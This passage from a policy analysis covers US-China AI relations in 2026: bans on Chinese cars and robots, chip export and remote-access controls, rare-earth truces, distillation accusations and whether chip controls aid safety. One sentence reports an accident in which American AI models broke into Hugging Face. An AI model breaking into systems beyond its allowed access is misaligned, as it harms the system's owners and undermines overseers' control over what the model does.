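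A US rule of January 2025 bans new passenger cars with Chinese or Russian software for automated driving or outside communication from model year 2027, and those with Chinese or Russian hardware for outside communication from model year 2030. The Commerce Department warned that an adversary could collect data on drivers or take control of cars remotely (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Finalizes Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chains*, 2025). The rule also bars companies with close enough ties to China from selling new connected cars with such technology, even if they build the cars in the United States. Hogan Lovells noted that it also bars these companies from offering commercial self-driving services there.

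Congress may soon make the restrictions on cars harder to reverse. In early December 2026, leaders of both parties announced a deal on the Connected Vehicle Security Act, which would ban Chinese vehicles for at least 15 years. The House expected to vote the following week, and the bill would need a two-thirds majority to pass, according to Stumpf in *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042*.

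The bill's supporters are open about their economic motives. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in the committee's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026) that the bill would protect American manufacturing and "level the playing field". He then called Chinese cars "rolling data collection devices". *Senate punts bill to permanently ban Chinese cars until after midterm elections* (Cappelletti and Tang, 2026) reported that an earlier version covered any company with more than 15% Chinese ownership, which could have included Mercedes-Benz. Passive Chinese investors own nearly 20% of Mercedes-Benz. Trump has repeatedly said that Chinese companies are welcome to build cars in the United States if they employ Americans.

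The security concern can be real even when it also serves carmakers' interests. Millions of connected cars could record sensitive places, and a hostile update could disable them all at once. But a ban meant to protect industry as well as security gives Beijing little reason to offer safeguards, because even perfect ones might not open the market.

The FCC's bans are broader in one way, because they depend on where a product comes from rather than who makes it. The commission banned new foreign-made drones in December 2025 and routers in March 2026, according to Pillsbury, and added mobile robots, including humanoid and four-legged ones, on 28 July 2026 (FCC, 2026). An American company that builds its robots in Shenzhen or Germany now needs permission from the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security to sell a new model in the United States. A Chinese walking robot could pass every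 test for falls and still have no American buyers, so its manufacturer would gain little from mutual recognition.

The drone ban also shows how regulators can narrow such rules. The FCC first covered all foreign-made drones, then exempted some that the Pentagon considered safe, and eventually removed toy drones, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*. The FCC could likewise restrict other products based on what a hostile actor could do with them. A talking toy would be of little use to a spy if it had no camera and its conversations stayed on an American company's servers. A car would pose a greater risk because it has cameras, tracks its precise location and is heavy enough to kill people.

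More products could be acceptable if they worked without an internet connection, kept their data in the buyer's country, or installed updates only after a local company had inspected and signed them. An inspector could still miss a well-hidden flaw, which matters more in a car than in a toy. Beijing could ask for the same protections on American products, so the two countries might at least agree on how to test whether a device stays offline.

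## How chip controls and trade disputes limit cooperation

The American bans on Chinese cars and robots are part of a wider economic contest in which AI chips are the most important product. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and China restricts sales of metals that American factories need. These disputes can affect the AI dialogue because the same officials handle both.

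### What American companies may still sell

Since October 2022 the United States has barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The controls also cover many chips made abroad with American technology.

Trump loosened the chip export controls in January 2026 for one older but still powerful chip, Nvidia's H200, and its equivalents. Officials used to refuse such sales by default, but under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they now consider each application on its merits. The seller must show that American customers won't have to wait for their own chips, and it may ship China at most half as many as it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples, and the Chinese buyer must check who uses the chips remotely.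 The United States also collects a 25% tariff when the chips pass through on their way from Taiwan, where Nvidia has them made.

Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

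Beijing then held back most of the chips. In August it let in a small number under its own import licences, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips under its American licence but had to keep most outside the mainland. By November several companies had received about 10,000 each, while about 600,000 were still in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval. At the rate assumed earlier for a large training run, those 600,000 chips could perform 10²⁷ operations in about 48 days.

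Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why. Bessent said on 20 November that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, and that few Chinese orders had arrived.

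### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese company can use chips it doesn't own by sending its data to a data centre in Malaysia, training a model there and downloading the result. The Commerce Department issued a rule against this on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later.

Sellers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, or to their foreign subsidiaries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit is 12 million points of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so a data centre reaches the limit with about 760 of them. In 100 days, those chips could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, less than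 1/380 of a training run of 10²⁷ operations. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough computing power for ordinary business, but far too little to train a frontier model.

Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work among several buildings. Operators that already exceed the limit have until about 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Sellers also need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of smuggling. Shipments to qualifying American companies in those countries are exempt. The department is taking comments until 19 January and could still change the rule.

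The rule depends on sellers and operators knowing who their customers are. A Chinese company could rent computing power through a firm in a third country that hides its owners, and the operator might not check closely if the customer pays on time.

### Rare earths and China's own chips

China's best means of retaliation is its control of rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Manufacturers use some of them in the strong magnets inside electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

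In April 2025, during a tariff fight, China began requiring licences to export seven of these metals. The resulting shortages threatened to stop factories in the United States and Europe (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*). China still requires the licences.

The next round showed how quickly the two countries can escalate. At the end of September 2025, Washington extended its export restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by those companies. Ten days later, Beijing added five more rare earths to its export control list and claimed control over some foreign products that contained Chinese rare earths, much as Washington does with chips. Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, and both governments then suspended their new rules for a year. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) records the American suspension.

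On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The trade truce ends on the same day. A separate suspension of export restrictions on minerals that chipmakers use, such as gallium and germanium, lasts until 27 January, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). A new trade war could therefore begin during the AI dialogue's first winter.

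China is also trying to make the American controls irrelevant by building its own chips. Every H200 that Alibaba buys is a sale lost to Huawei, which needs revenue to design better chips and customers who will write software for them. That probably explains why Beijing turned away hundreds of thousands of chips that Chinese companies wanted. If Beijing expects Washington to tighten the controls again, it has good reason to accept worse chips for a few years.

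### Copying a model through its answers

The two governments also disagree about *distillation*, which means training one model on the answers of another. A developer might put a million programming problems to a strong model, save the answers and train a weaker model to produce similar ones. The developer never sees the strong model's weights, but the weaker model gains some of its skill for much less than the strong model cost to develop.

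Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission, and counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that several American agencies issued a joint advisory on the practice in September. The agencies named six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

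China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a neutral and common technique and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry also accused Washington of trying to monopolize computing power.

The ministry is right that the technique is common, and Chinese developers who publish their weights can hardly stop Americans from learning from their models. But its reply did not address the fraudulent accounts, which are the strongest part of Anthropic's complaint. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's count, and the company has a commercial interest in the dispute. How much the copying helped is also unclear, because the accused companies have capable researchers of their own.

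The dispute makes some safety work harder because it gives American companies more reason to block Chinese accounts, including those of researchers who want to test American models for dangers. But it should not stop the two countries from sharing examples of misuse, because a few hundred blocked requests would be almost worthless as training data compared with 16 million full exchanges.

### Keeping safety apart from trade

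American officials have tried to protect the AI talks by leaving chips out of them. Before the September summit, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not on the agenda. Stanciuc noted that Beijing has wanted to reopen these controls more consistently than any other issue.

This approach lets Washington seek warnings and safeguards without paying for them in chips. Beijing gets recognition as an equal in AI and calmer relations, and it doesn't have to accept the controls as legitimate. In 2026 it worked better than one might expect:

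| Summit | Result on AI | Dispute at about the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Agreement to hold a dialogue | American guidance on chip sales to Chinese companies abroad |
| Washington, September | AI dialogue and incident channel | Accusations of mass copying |
| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in military decisions, by Bessent's account | Rule on rented chips |

In the May dispute, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters two weeks after the summit that they needed licences to supply Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. The copying advisory came out about two weeks before Xi reached Washington. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but repeated in the same statement that it was willing to talk about AI risks. The November rule took effect the day Trump and Xi met. China's foreign ministry had called the rule economic coercion,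 according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), but Xi still greeted Trump at the airport.

None of these results required either country to give up much, so they are a weak test of whether cooperation can survive disputes over chips and trade. In talks about inspections or limits on training, an offended government would have more to withhold. The November rule may already have hurt cooperation, since no formal session of the AI dialogue is publicly known, but there is no direct evidence that chips were the reason.

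Disputes over other issues can interrupt cooperation even on a problem that harms both countries, as happened with climate change. John Kerry, President Biden's climate envoy, wanted to keep climate cooperation separate from the two countries' other quarrels. In September 2021 Wang Yi warned him that an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later turn into desert too. In August 2022 China suspended the climate talks, along with cooperation on narcotics, over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Biden and Xi agreed to resume the climate talks that November. In July 2024 China also suspended talks on nuclear arms control, after only one round, because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

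Neither government can keep AI talks separate from chip disputes on its own. Washington can leave chips off the agenda, but Beijing can still cancel a meeting because of them. Beijing is more likely to cancel a prominent meeting that Washington plainly wants. Cancelling routine contact between engineers is a less useful protest, which is one reason to hand the incident channel to technical staff early.

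### Trading safety for chips

The United States and China could instead negotiate over model releases and chip controls together. Suppose the United States wants Chinese developers to delay releasing the weights of their most dangerous models, which would benefit the United States by 6 units and harm China by 2. Looser chip controls would benefit China by 5 and harm the United States by 3. Neither country would make its concession alone, but if they trade one for the other, each gains 3.

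This works only if Washington thinks it loses less than 6 on the chips. Someone who believes computing power will decide who leads the world would put the loss far higher. Linking can also endanger a measure that both countries already want. If the incident channel is worth 2 to each side, and they make it depend on a chip deal with a one-in-four chance of success, its expected value falls to 0.5. The two countries would do better to keep such measures separate and bargain only over those that one side would otherwise refuse.

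The truce of 2025 was a bargain of this kind. Trump lowered tariffs, and China agreed to act against the ingredients of fentanyl, buy soybeans and pause its newest rare-earth export controls. After the meeting, Trump said he would allow sales of H200 chips to China. The truce has prevented a return to that year's trade war, though each extension has been short.

The H200 gave Washington little leverage because Beijing did not want its companies to depend on the chip. Beijing would presumably value the newest chips and chipmaking machines much more, but Washington is least willing to sell those. This fits Sheehan's advice to walk away if Beijing demanded chips in return for cooperation on safety, since Washington would probably be unwilling to make any offer that interested Beijing.

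Trump may also be unable to keep his promises on technology policy. *Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen with little left to trade* (Wong, 2026) argues that this policy is no longer a flexible tool for the president. The House has passed a bill to control remote access to chips. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026). If Congress takes over these decisions, Beijing will have less reason to make concessions in return for a president's promise.

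Chip controls and diplomacy affect each other even when officials keep them formally separate. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, is under investigation on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In November Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Megaspeed's supply. Trump suggested that Lutnick, the commerce secretary, might have held off to avoid a "blow up" with China. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive a few days earlier, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

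### Why many Americans distrust the talks

Critics of cooperation argue that China uses talks to win concessions or time. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, said the 2026 summits had achieved Xi's goal, "to keep dragging things out and keep talking", according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, came close to confirming this when he said China had learned to carry out its promises "step by step", which leaves it something to withhold if Washington becomes tougher.

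The United States loses time to talks only if it delays something useful because of them. The Megaspeed affair suggests that this can happen. But the November rule shows that Washington can also tighten its controls during a summit, and China would be building its own chips with or without talks. The H200 decision came before the AI dialogue began, so Beijing did not win it by offering to discuss safety. American officials could reduce the risk further by saying publicly that no chip decision will wait for a meeting on AI.

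The critics' second argument is that China breaks its promises. By late November China was on track to buy the soybeans it had promised for 2026, but it had made only a fraction of the other farm purchases it promised. Rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war. The 2015 promise on commercial hacking is another bad precedent.

This record is a good reason to prefer promises the United States can check, such as soybean shipments or the release date of a model's weights, over promises about secret hacking. Beijing has complaints too. Its foreign ministry said the November rule went against what the two leaders had agreed, but did not identify a specific promise.

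The third argument, made by Bessent, is that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A lead gives defenders time to repair software, but Epoch AI estimates that the lead in hacking is only six to seven months. A lead also offers no protection against accidents with American models, such as when they broke into Hugging Face, and it would not help Washington find out who was responsible for a blackout. The United States can therefore pursue a lead and still want a contact in Beijing it can call about such incidents.

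### Why Beijing distrusts them too

Many in Beijing suspect that Americans use AI safety as a pretext for holding China back. They can point to McGuire's plan to constrain Chinese AI more than American AI, and to Lutnick's boast about American dominance when CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek. Anthropic, which warns about the dangers of AI, also supports strict chip controls and left Chinese organisations out of Project Glasswing.

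The suspicion that the United States uses AI safety as a cover for holding China back is partly right about motives. The January rule on the H200 is meant to stop China's computing capacity from exceeding America's. But Washington says so openly, so it has little need for safety as a cover. Safety concerns have also led to restrictions on Americans, as when the Trump administration forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. Trump himself has dismissed the safety warnings as a plot to help China, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are an American scheme against it.

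Xi's call for human control over AI and the *Qiushi* essay also suggest that China has its own reasons to worry. Beijing could judge each proposal by whether it would bind American developers equally. By that standard, it would readily accept a requirement to test every frontier model for help with biological weapons, but would reject a limit on training that applied only to China.

### Whether chip controls make AI safer

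The safety case for chip controls depends on the size of the American lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, a leader that is far ahead can take more precautions without losing. The controls could therefore improve safety if they widen the lead and American developers use the extra time to take precautions.

Chip controls have hurt Chinese developers. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China about 15%. McGuire, who favours tighter controls, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

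A large gap in chips produces a much smaller gap in time. Suppose both countries triple their computing power each year, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds. Each country's effective computing power then grows ninefold a year. If the United States has g times as much as China, China reaches the same level after

ln(g) / ln(9) years.

| American advantage in computing power | Chinese delay |
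|---|---|
| 2 times | About 4 months |
| 5 times | About 9 months |
| 20 times | About 16 months |

The fivefold gap that Pilz and colleagues found would mean a delay of about nine months, close to CAISI's May 2026 estimate that DeepSeek's best model was eight months behind. The match may be partly luck, because a country's total supply of chips isn't the same as what one company can use for one model, and copying models through their outputs shortens the delay. Even without controls, China would probably have fewer AI chips than the United States, so the controls account for only part of the gap. On these assumptions, even controls strict enough to raise the American advantage from 5 to 20 times would add only about seven and a half months to the delay.

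Chips may matter more in the future. Companies need them to run models as well as to train them, so if AI does most AI research, a country with 20 times as many chips can put 20 times as many copies of a model to work on it. The delay could then grow over time, which is supporters' best reason to keep the controls and Beijing's best reason to fear them.

The chip controls did not stop Beijing from accepting two small steps in 2026, the dialogue and the incident channel. Opponents' argument that the controls destroy China's reason to cooperate is stronger for larger steps. Beijing already has little reason to accept a freeze that would preserve the American lead, and the controls give it cause to suspect any inspector of spying for the export-control office. As China replaces foreign chips with its own, American sales records will also become less useful for counting the chips China has.

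American leverage may shrink too. If Chinese chips catch up in five years, Washington could get more for easing the controls now than later, but it can wait if Bessent is right that China is "many years behind". Beijing's refusal of the H200 suggests that it would rather go without the chips than make a deal it cannot rely on.

How much the controls help safety also depends on how American companies use the time they gain. A company eight months ahead of its Chinese rivals could spend two extra months testing a model and still be six months ahead. But its American competitors might be only weeks behind, and chip controls on China don't slow them down.
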